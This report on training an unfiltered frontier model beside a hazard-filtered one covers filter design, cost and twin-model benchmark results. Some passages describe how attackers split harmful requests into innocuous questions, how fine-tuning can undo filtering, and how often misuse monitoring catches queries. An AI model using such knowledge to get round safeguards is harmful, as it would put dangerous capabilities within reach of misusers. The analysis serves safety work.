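# Training a second, unfiltered frontier model beside a hazard-filtered one: cost and capability parity

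## The proposal to train an unfiltered model beside a filtered one

Hazard filtering removes text that teaches dangerous capabilities, such as detailed weapons biology, from an AI model's training data. A model that has never seen such text is hard to turn into a source of weapons advice, but it is also less useful to people who need the same knowledge for their work, such as vaccine designers and biodefence researchers. One proposed remedy is to train two frontier (leading-edge) models, with a filtered one for the public and an unfiltered one for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In its fullest form, the proposal calls for a duplicate run, which is a complete second pretraining run that follows the same recipe but keeps the hazardous text.

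### How developers build a frontier model

A large language model is a network of numerical parameters, called weights, that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers set the weights in stages, of which pretraining is the first and longest. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and after every batch a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Midtraining, or annealing, is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining. The developer refreshes the learning rate, which controls how far each batch can move the weights, and adds more high-quality and specialist text. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at tasks) and training to refuse harmful requests.

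*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its capabilities, more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as the stage that draws them out in a usable form. On that account, a developer who wants a model not to know something has to act early. Unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model, tends to fail once an adversary fine-tunes the model for even a few steps.

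During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. They can resume from a checkpoint after a crash, or use it as the shared starting point for two different models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a family of models with 101 checkpoints from pretraining and another 11 from annealing.

### How a filter works

The filter used for the same family of 6.9-billion-parameter models is unusually well documented. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep models ignorant of biology that serves as a harmless proxy for bioweapons knowledge. Their pipeline starts with a blocklist of key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the target topics. Software then searched every training document for those terms, and about 92 per cent of pretraining documents passed without further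 review. The search is plain string matching, so it takes very little compute.

Documents with two or more blocked terms go to a classifier, a small model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text. The blocklist alone cannot separate hazardous documents from the many harmless ones that contain a word like "pathogen". The classifier gives each flagged document a probability of being hazardous. The filter removes documents above a threshold and returns the rest to the training set.

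Filtering shrinks the corpus and lowers its share of scientific text. In one variant, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept that share about the same. They did not apply every step at every stage. In pretraining they removed everything the blocklist flagged, 8.4 per cent of documents, and they used the classifier only on the midtraining data, replacing about 5 per cent of it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language post on the same work, calls this combination the most effective. The filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their smaller datasets, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Choices like these determine what differs between a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart besides the hazardous text.

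Filters can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford tested this using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their training algorithm either skips the update for a medical token or replaces the token with a placeholder, and it keeps the rest of the document. Dropping whole documents to catch a few sentences also discards a good deal of harmless text.

### Why one text has two kinds of reader

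*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) shows that the harmfulness of a request can depend on who is asking and why, which the wording may not reveal. Its example is the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer is useful both to a vaccine designer and to someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request into a series of such questions, each of which looks like coursework.

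A filter cannot distinguish between users, because it is applied before the model has any. Everyone gets the same model, wherever the developer sets the threshold. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that a developer who relies on filtering has to train two models to have one that can discuss advanced virology in a vetted laboratory and another that cannot. The first may serve only a small share of total demand. Wybitul estimated from Anthropic's usage data that a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

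### Four ways to serve both groups

In a duplicate run, the developer repeats pretraining and midtraining on unfiltered data, then post-trains the resulting model for vetted users. This specialist model is trained on the withheld knowledge from the start, mixed in with everything else, and the developer pays for a second final training run.

In a late branch, the developer copies the nearly finished filtered model and trains the copy further on the withheld text. The two models share most of their training computation, but the copy may not learn the withheld material as thoroughly as a model that sees it throughout training.

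A developer can produce both models from one training run by steering what the model learns from hazardous text into a dedicated set of weights, then deleting those weights from the public copy and keeping them in the specialist one. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied GRAM to any production model.

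A developer could instead train one unfiltered model and apply different safeguards to different users, which requires no second set of weights. Public users would face refusals and classifiers that screen requests and answers, while vetted users would face fewer of these safeguards. The model serving the public would still contain the hazardous knowledge, so anyone who defeated the screening could get at it. How much a second training run would improve on this is disputed.

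The late branch produces the specialist version by fine-tuning the filtered model on the withheld text, so it depends on fine-tuning being able to reverse the filtering. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that filtering protein models was effective and selective but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. This weakens the safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download, but it helps a developer who wants to make the specialist version. O'Brien and colleagues mention an even cheaper option. Their filtered models could use hazardous text placed in the prompt, so a provider might keep one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a restricted database.

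### How the idea developed

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Greenblatt, 2024), written with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, described an early version of the proposal in January 2024. Under this plan, the developer would remove biology data, especially synthetic biology and virology, from the training corpus and check that the resulting model was weak in the subject. If some users needed the knowledge, the developer would fine-tune a copy on the excluded data and offer it through a separate channel. Its users would show a passport or similar proof of identity and pay perhaps five times the normal price, partly to fund monitoring.

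That plan gives trusted users access through a late branch, and it does not require a specialist model that nobody can trick. Greenblatt supposed that an attacker needs 100 answers to make progress and that monitoring has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each dangerous query. The chance of catching the attacker in time is then 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 per cent. This calculation assumes that each query is caught or missed independently, so the result is too high if one trick fools the monitor every time. Greenblatt also restricted the two-model plan to biology. He thought the main model would probably be capable of cybercrime whatever the developer did, which would leave no cyber capability to reserve for a separate channel and make the plan less suitable for security professionals than for virologists.

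In a 2025 discussion of the general problem of access, Wybitul called separate models the most straightforward approach. They resist attack well, since the unauthorised knowledge is absent from the weights. But he judged them impractical because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. A later refinement of the late branch splits the models at the end of midtraining. The general model goes straight to post-training, while the unfiltered model is first pretrained further on the withheld text and then post-trained separately.

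Roland and colleagues call separately trained models a "gold standard" for access control but too expensive at frontier scale. Some of this pessimism comes from counting many models. Their comparison has five capability profiles and so requires five runs, and Wybitul's has dozens, whereas one public model and one specialist model require only two. However, Anthropic describes even the two-model case as "prohibitive", without giving a figure. Researchers in this literature have mainly used the full duplicate run as an ideal against which to measure cheaper methods.

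### Which developers filter, and whether any has trained a duplicate

By August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had cited public statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google about filtering harmful pretraining data. Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had given precise details of what it removed, how it did so, how much it removed or what success it measured. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive". OpenAI made one of the more specific statements in the model card for its open-weights model, which Fortune also quotes, writing that it filtered for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Anthropic has described an experiment in which it used a classifier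 to identify harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for removal.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI joined them in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that it did so by cutting hacking data. O'Brien (2026) thought the effect on Moonshot's private benchmarks looked weak. Moonshot also does not seem to have done a second pretraining run. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the model's size that it shares a base with its predecessor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and differs mainly in post-training.

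No frontier developer is known to have trained a full, unfiltered duplicate of a filtered model. The specialist models that developers offer to vetted users, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences, are versions of a general flagship with further training. The nearest public example of a duplicate run comes from EleutherAI, which trained an unfiltered baseline and filtered models with the same settings except for the data. Those models have about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters, and EleutherAI trained them to measure the effects of filtering, not to serve a second group of customers. Frontier developers disclose little about pretraining, so their silence is only weak evidence that none of them has an unfiltered duplicate internally.

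### What parity means

Capability parity means that the two models, at the same date, perform equally well on tasks outside the filtered domain. They are supposed to differ within it. Parity matters because a virologist with vetted access to the unfiltered model also writes code and runs statistics, and will go back to the public model for that work if the unfiltered one is worse at it.

Where the domain ends is partly a matter of choice. O'Brien and colleagues measured general knowledge on 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, leaving out four close to biology. They scored school and college biology separately, as harmless knowledge that a filter ought to spare. Roland and colleagues use a finer measure, the compute ratio. It takes a model's prediction error on some kind of text, finds the training step at which an unfiltered baseline had the same error, and divides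 that step by the baseline's final one:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{baseline step with the same error}}{\text{baseline's final step}}$$

A ratio of 1 on general text means parity. A ratio of 0.95 means the model predicts such text as well as the baseline did 95 per cent of the way through its training. The ratio measures only text prediction, so two models with equal ratios could still differ as agents after post-training.

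Whether the two models are equally capable on the first day depends on their training. Both follow the same recipe on slightly different data, so a gap between them could come from the missing text, the text that replaced it, randomness in training, or post-training that went better for one model. Researchers can test for parity by training both models and comparing them.

Parity over time depends on whether the developer gives both models the same later training. According to Maier, Moonshot got from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro largely by using much more computing power for reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. If an unfiltered version of K3 had matched it in every general skill at launch, that version would have fallen behind when K3.1 Pro came out, and stayed behind until Moonshot gave it the same reinforcement learning.

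## What a second training run costs

A duplicate run costs mainly chip time, and the chip time depends on how much arithmetic the training takes. Engineers count arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total for pretraining:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

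Predicting a token takes 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more operations per weight. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the rule counts only the weights the token passes through.

Training a model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, whatever the text is about. An unfiltered model therefore takes as much compute as a filtered one of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, that is about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each.

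### From arithmetic to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such a count into money. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, and their formula is:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak FLOP per second is the fastest a chip can calculate. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>, the figure for Nvidia's H800 chip with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a run achieves. Runs fall short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3600 converts seconds to hours, so the fraction gives a number of chip-hours. The price is the rent for one chip for one hour.

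The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At 35 per cent utilisation, a chip performs 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.35 × 3600, or about 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup>, operations an hour. The run would therefore take about 400 million chip-hours and cost $0.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need five and a half months. On the same assumptions, each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained would cost about $37,000, so a research group could afford to train several.

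Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15 and 35 per cent and prices between $1.50 and $3. The large run costs $0.6 billion at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $2.8 billion at the lowest utilisation and highest price. They chose the utilisation range for the H800, which has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. A developer with H100s could probably do better than the middle of that range. Training with 8-bit numbers raises the H800's peak speed to 1.513 × 10<sup>15</sup> in their calculation, which would cut the $0.8 billion cost to about $0.5 billion if utilisation stayed the same.

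Rents, by contrast, have risen. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. That would raise a $2 rate to $2.60 and the cost of the run to just over $1 billion. Owning the chips is cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at $35 billion for the equivalent of some 700,000 H100s. A typical site of about that size costs a further $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Together, the capital and operating costs come to about $1.30 per chip-hour over five years of constant use, excluding interest.

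The $0.8 billion estimate is for Grok 4, a large model released in July 2025, and duplicating a newer flagship would probably cost more. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use around ten times as much compute as Grok 4's, or 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would cost $8 billion on the same chips at the same rent. Chips have tended to become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, which lowers the estimate to between $5 billion and $6 billion. This is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models from after early 2025.

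### Why reinforcement learning costs more per operation

The rule of 6 and the 35 per cent utilisation suit pretraining, in which the model processes existing text in large batches. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its own attempts at a task and then learn from them. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes the usual 6. Generation also lowers utilisation, because the model produces an attempt one token at a time and the chips must wait for the weights to load from memory at every step. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

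The split between the two kinds of training therefore affects the cost substantially. Suppose that half of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP went to pretraining at 35 per cent utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent. Pretraining would then cost $0.4 billion and reinforcement learning $1.4 billion, for a total of $1.8 billion. At 5 per cent utilisation, the reinforcement learning would cost $2.8 billion. At 1 per cent it would cost $14 billion, close to the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025, so the bottom of the appendix's range can hardly apply to a run of this size.

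For a developer planning a duplicate model, the second pretraining run may be the smaller part of the expense. The total depends on how much post-training the developer has to repeat.

### What the developer buys only once

Developers experiment extensively before the final training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu list the other uses of R&D compute: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that other models generate), tests of ideas before a developer commits to them, and models that are never released. A duplicate can reuse almost all of this. The developer already knows which network design, data mixture and learning rate work, because the filtered model used them. The synthetic data already exists too, and only the part the filter removed needs attention.

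The second run also takes less staff work and involves fewer failed runs than the first, because engineers have already written and debugged the training software. Chips will still break down, but the developer does not have to repeat the experiments that failed. Staff still have to monitor the run, test the model in the restored subjects and check the identity of its users.

Denain and Wu argue that if most of the spending goes to finding out what works, a rival who learns this from the leaders can reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. A developer that repeats its own recipe is better placed than any rival because it has the code, the data and the records of every experiment. The evidence on whether companies catch up in this way is mixed, but the developer has this advantage either way.

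### How small a part of the bill final runs are

Developers seldom publish how they divide their computing, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those totals with the cost of training each company's released models, which they estimated using the formula above. They matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model some months before its release. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

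Final training runs, including both pretraining and post-training, accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax.

These shares have wide margins of error. Because utilisation and price are uncertain, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from their ranges. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share drops to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. The lower figure is more relevant here, since a developer duplicating a language model has no reason to train its video generator twice. It is somewhat too low, however, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but could not remove its experiments from the total.

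Z.ai's total excludes the cost of computers the company owns, so final runs look like a larger share of its spending than they are. All the shares measure spending, which is the right measure for a budget. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The age of the figures is a more serious concern. OpenAI's covers 2024 and the others end in 2025, and developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning.

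### How much a second model adds

From these shares it is easy to work out what a second model adds. Let *s* be the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs, and let *r* be the fraction of a final run that the developer repeats for the second model. If everything else carries over, then

$$\text{rise in R\&D compute spending} = s \times r$$

A full duplicate, including post-training, has *r* = 1. A late branch has a much smaller *r*, which depends on where the two models separate and how much withheld text the copy has to learn. The table uses 5 per cent as an example.

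| Developer | R&D compute spending | *s* | Added cost at *r* = 1 | Added cost at *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million (9.6%) | $24 million (0.5%) |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million (12.3%) | $1.3 million (0.6%) |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million (22.6%) | $1.6 million (1.1%) |

So a company that trained an unfiltered duplicate of every model it released in a year, including small and cheap ones, would spend between a tenth and a quarter more on R&D compute. Few would do that, and a developer could instead duplicate only its flagship.

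The rule may understate the cost, because it assumes that the specialist model needs no experiments of its own. If it needs extra experiments that cost a fraction *e* of the existing non-final spending, the rise becomes *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *e*. With OpenAI's share for *s* and 5 per cent for *e*, a full duplicate adds 14.1 per cent instead of 9.6, and a late branch adds 5.0 per cent instead of 0.5. The cost of a late branch therefore depends almost entirely on whether researchers can reuse the public model's recipe without further tuning, rather than on the amount of extra training.

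### The cost of the filter

Filtering adds little to the cost of a training run. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.83 per cent as much compute to filter their data as to train a model. At the same percentage, filtering for an $800 million run would cost under $7 million.

The filter's share is probably even smaller for a frontier model. Filtering compute grows with the amount of text, while training compute grows with the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. If a developer applied the same filter to the data for a model with a trillion active parameters, about 145 times as many as O'Brien's models have, the filter's share would fall below 0.01 per cent. Even a much larger and more accurate classifier would add little to the cost. In any case, the filter is part of the cost of the public model, not the duplicate.

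### Chips that the next model cannot use

A developer that trains a duplicate model gives up the other work those chips could have done. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic could probably use more than 1 million. At 35 per cent utilisation, 400 million chip-hours would occupy OpenAI's entire fleet for ten days, or a fleet of 1 million for seventeen days. No developer would stop all its other work for this, so in practice the duplicate would occupy part of the fleet for months.

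How far a second run delays the next public model depends on where the developer finds the compute. If it splits a fixed budget for final runs evenly, each model gets half the compute that a single one would have had. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, that is what the leading runs used about five months earlier. This would be a long delay in a market where, by late 2026, leading developers release new models every few weeks. If the developer instead spreads the loss over all its R&D, the delay is much shorter. If final runs take the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI, a second set adds 9.6 per cent to the total. A company whose computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, makes that up in a little over three weeks.

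Developers could also rent more chips, but the extra ones cost more than the average. In May 2026 Epoch AI said that supply was tight and that Anthropic was paying up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, which is an upper limit because the deal also covers part of the other data centre. At that price, the example run would cost $2.3 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on higher-cost short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and blamed this for most of the fall in its profit margin.

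The extra cost of a second run on capacity a developer has already paid for depends on whether that capacity would otherwise sit idle. Fortune's Shawn Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and 70 per cent of them by value cannot be cancelled. Anthropic must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. A duplicate run would cost almost nothing extra if weak customer demand left chips idle, but it would displace sales if demand were strong. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so $0.8 billion of computing corresponds to about $1.4 billion of revenue. That ratio is an average over all uses, including research that brings in no immediate revenue, so turning away paying customers could lose more.

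Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that the company keeps a minimum of compute for developing models even if this makes it harder to serve customers, according to a third-party summary, Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A specialist model would have to compete for that reserve with the next flagship, which serves many more people.

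### The cost per vetted user

Whether users could afford the specialist model depends partly on how many share its $0.8 billion training cost. As an illustration, 10,000 vetted users would each pay $80,000, and 200,000 would each pay $4,000. A late branch at 5 per cent of the cost would reduce these shares to $4,000 and $200. A full duplicate of a run ten times as large as Grok 4's, at the extrapolated $5.5 billion, would raise them to $550,000 and $27,500. These figures cover training one model once and exclude the cost of serving it or replacing it when newer public models come out.

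Institutions would pay most of these bills. A drug company with 100 vetted researchers would owe $8 million at the $80,000 rate and $400,000 at the $4,000 rate. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. By Sacra's figures, they paid $26.1 billion in total, an average of about $2.2 million each. A $400,000 bill would fit easily into a budget of that size, but an $8 million bill would be several times what a typical large customer already spends with Anthropic.

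A developer could also recover the money by charging more for use, as in Greenblatt's plan for a roughly fivefold price. Anthropic has since charged that markup, though not for a separately pretrained model. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reports that the company offered Claude Mythos, which it then restricted to a consortium of organisations, at five times the price of its Opus model. Mythos was priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which makes the premium on output $100 per million tokens. If all of that premium went towards training, a user would have to generate 800 million tokens to cover $80,000, or 40 million to cover $4,000.

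A scientist who types questions will not come near 800 million tokens, but a laboratory running agents might. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological datasets, although that count may include text the agents read as well as text they wrote. Not all of the premium would be available to pay for training, because a larger model also costs more to serve.

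A developer that sees the specialist model as necessary for filtering the public one could spread its cost across the whole business instead of charging it only to vetted users. The $0.8 billion is 2.4 per cent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

### Compared with what developers spend now

The best public figures on a frontier developer's spending come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the previous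 six months, according to a November amendment to the filing. Epoch AI puts the annual rate at close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

The $0.8 billion example is 2 per cent of $40 billion a year. The worst case in Denain and Wu's ranges, $2.8 billion, is 7 per cent, and the extrapolated run of late 2026 is about 14 per cent. The proportions are similar for OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

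The *s* × *r* rule requires a figure for R&D compute alone, but the $40 billion also pays for serving customers. Anthropic's total R&D expense can't be used instead, because it must include salaries or other costs. Research & Development World, the magazine that published Buntz, reports that expense as $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, which is more than the company's whole compute and infrastructure expense for those months.

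Using press reports that predate the filing, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, which makes training 60 per cent of the total. If that rough split still held, Anthropic would be spending about $24 billion a year on R&D compute. Final runs would account for $2.3 billion to $5.4 billion of that, using the lowest and highest of Denain and Wu's shares, and duplicating all of them would cost the same amount again. Late branches at *r* = 0.05 would cost $115 million to $270 million a year. Serving has probably grown faster than research since 2025, because revenue has risen so quickly. If R&D were 40 per cent of the total, full duplicates would cost $1.5 billion to $3.6 billion a year.

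Anthropic has called the cost of training two models prohibitive. That is hard to reconcile with its finances alone, since it held about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and a second run would raise its compute bill by something like 4 to 14 per cent. The description fits better if chips are the constraint, because a developer that already pays a premium for short-term capacity would have to divert chips from serving customers or training its next model.

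## How much filtered and unfiltered twins differ when pretraining ends

Several research groups have in effect done small duplicate runs by training twin models, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Comparing the twins at the end of pretraining shows how much they differ because of the missing text, before post-training adds further differences.

### Twins with 6.9 billion parameters

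O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest twins whose size is public. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion, half from the web and half from scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked examples of tasks. The team chose this length because it was enough for the unfiltered model to score above 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the proxy biology that the filters target.

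A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, whereas random guessing scores 25. The team therefore made two versions that are harder to game. The first drops the 405 questions that three other language models all got right from the answer options alone, leaving 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as its choice.

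The team made four filtered models by combining two filters with two training stages. In the table, "blocklist" means they removed everything the list flagged, and "classifier" means they removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also labeled hazardous. Scores are percentages of correct answers. Among the general tests, MMLU covers school and professional subjects, PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA involves predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag involves choosing a plausible continuation.

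| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Blocklist | Classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
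| Classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

On the cloze test, all four filtered models score close to chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they score 6 to 9 points below their unfiltered twins but well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps because the options still hint at the answer. Each model's score on these questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

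The general scores are harder to interpret. The model filtered with the blocklist in pretraining and the classifier in midtraining averages 57.9 per cent on the four general tests, against 56.1 for its unfiltered twin. Nearly all of that lead comes from LAMBADA, where the unfiltered model scores 47.1. Elsewhere, the same paper gives that model's LAMBADA score as 51.9, which would remove most of the lead. After the team trained both models briefly on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, they scored 61.6 and 61.7. The same training widened the filtered model's deficit on MMLU from one point to two. None of the tests shows a large general loss from filtering, but differences of a point or two are too unstable to attribute to the missing text.

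### How Anthropic arrived at 33 per cent

In August 2025, Anthropic published its own comparison, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. They describe the models' size only as "medium".

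Their headline result is that filtering cut performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent. The raw scores, on WMDP questions with four options, were 33.7 per cent for the unfiltered model and 30.8 per cent for the filtered one. That is a drop of 2.9 points. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of each score above chance:

$$\frac{\text{filtered accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered accuracy} - \text{chance}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

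The filtered model's margin over guessing was 33 per cent smaller than its twin's. Subtracting chance makes sense because a model with no knowledge of the subject would still score about 25. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so small errors in either score change the percentage considerably. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for each score. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28 to 39 per cent.

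The same formula gives larger reductions for O'Brien's twins. The model filtered with the blocklist in pretraining and the classifier in midtraining had a margin 50 per cent smaller than its twin's on the 868 questions and 84 per cent smaller on the cloze test. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different selections of questions and O'Brien's blocklist also removed a good deal of harmless text.

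Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy in advance poorly predicted the effect of filtering with it. They tested several classifiers on synthetic documents and scored them with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A large model given written instructions scored 0.96, and a small fine-tuned one scored 0.94. Yet when they added the large model as a second check on documents the small one had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased harmful knowledge. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who wants to know how much a filter will make two models differ therefore has to train and compare at least a small pair.

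### Measuring the gap in lost compute

Test scores have a floor at chance, so they cannot show how far below useful knowledge a model has fallen. Rathi and Radford instead measured how much compute the filter in effect wastes, which has no such floor. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They filtered out medicine rather than a dangerous subject because models this small are too weak to show any dangerous ability worth testing. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry or public health. They hoped to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject.

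The method starts with a series of unfiltered models of increasing size. On logarithmic scales, their prediction error on medical text falls along a nearly straight line as training compute rises. Rathi and Radford took the error of a filtered model, found the point on the line with the same error, and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to get there. If the filtered model used compute *C*<sub>f</sub> and the unfiltered one would need only *C*<sub>b</sub>, then

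$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest models, removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and removing single tokens gave one of more than 7000. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering thus predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

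The main series includes no model that small. Its smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 of the compute of its largest. A 30-fold slowdown therefore falls within the range that Rathi and Radford measured, but the 7000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolating well beyond it. It is safer to conclude that token removal caused a slowdown of at least several hundredfold.

Token filtering does so much better because medical text is scattered across documents. By the classifier's count, only about 23 per cent of documents contain no medical tokens. The document filter removed 18 per cent of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical, so it discarded non-medical text and still let through medical sentences in documents about other subjects. To label single tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity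 into features that people can interpret. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" may refer to medicine or computing.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of those labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a less accurate classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this also makes the filtered model worse at everything else.

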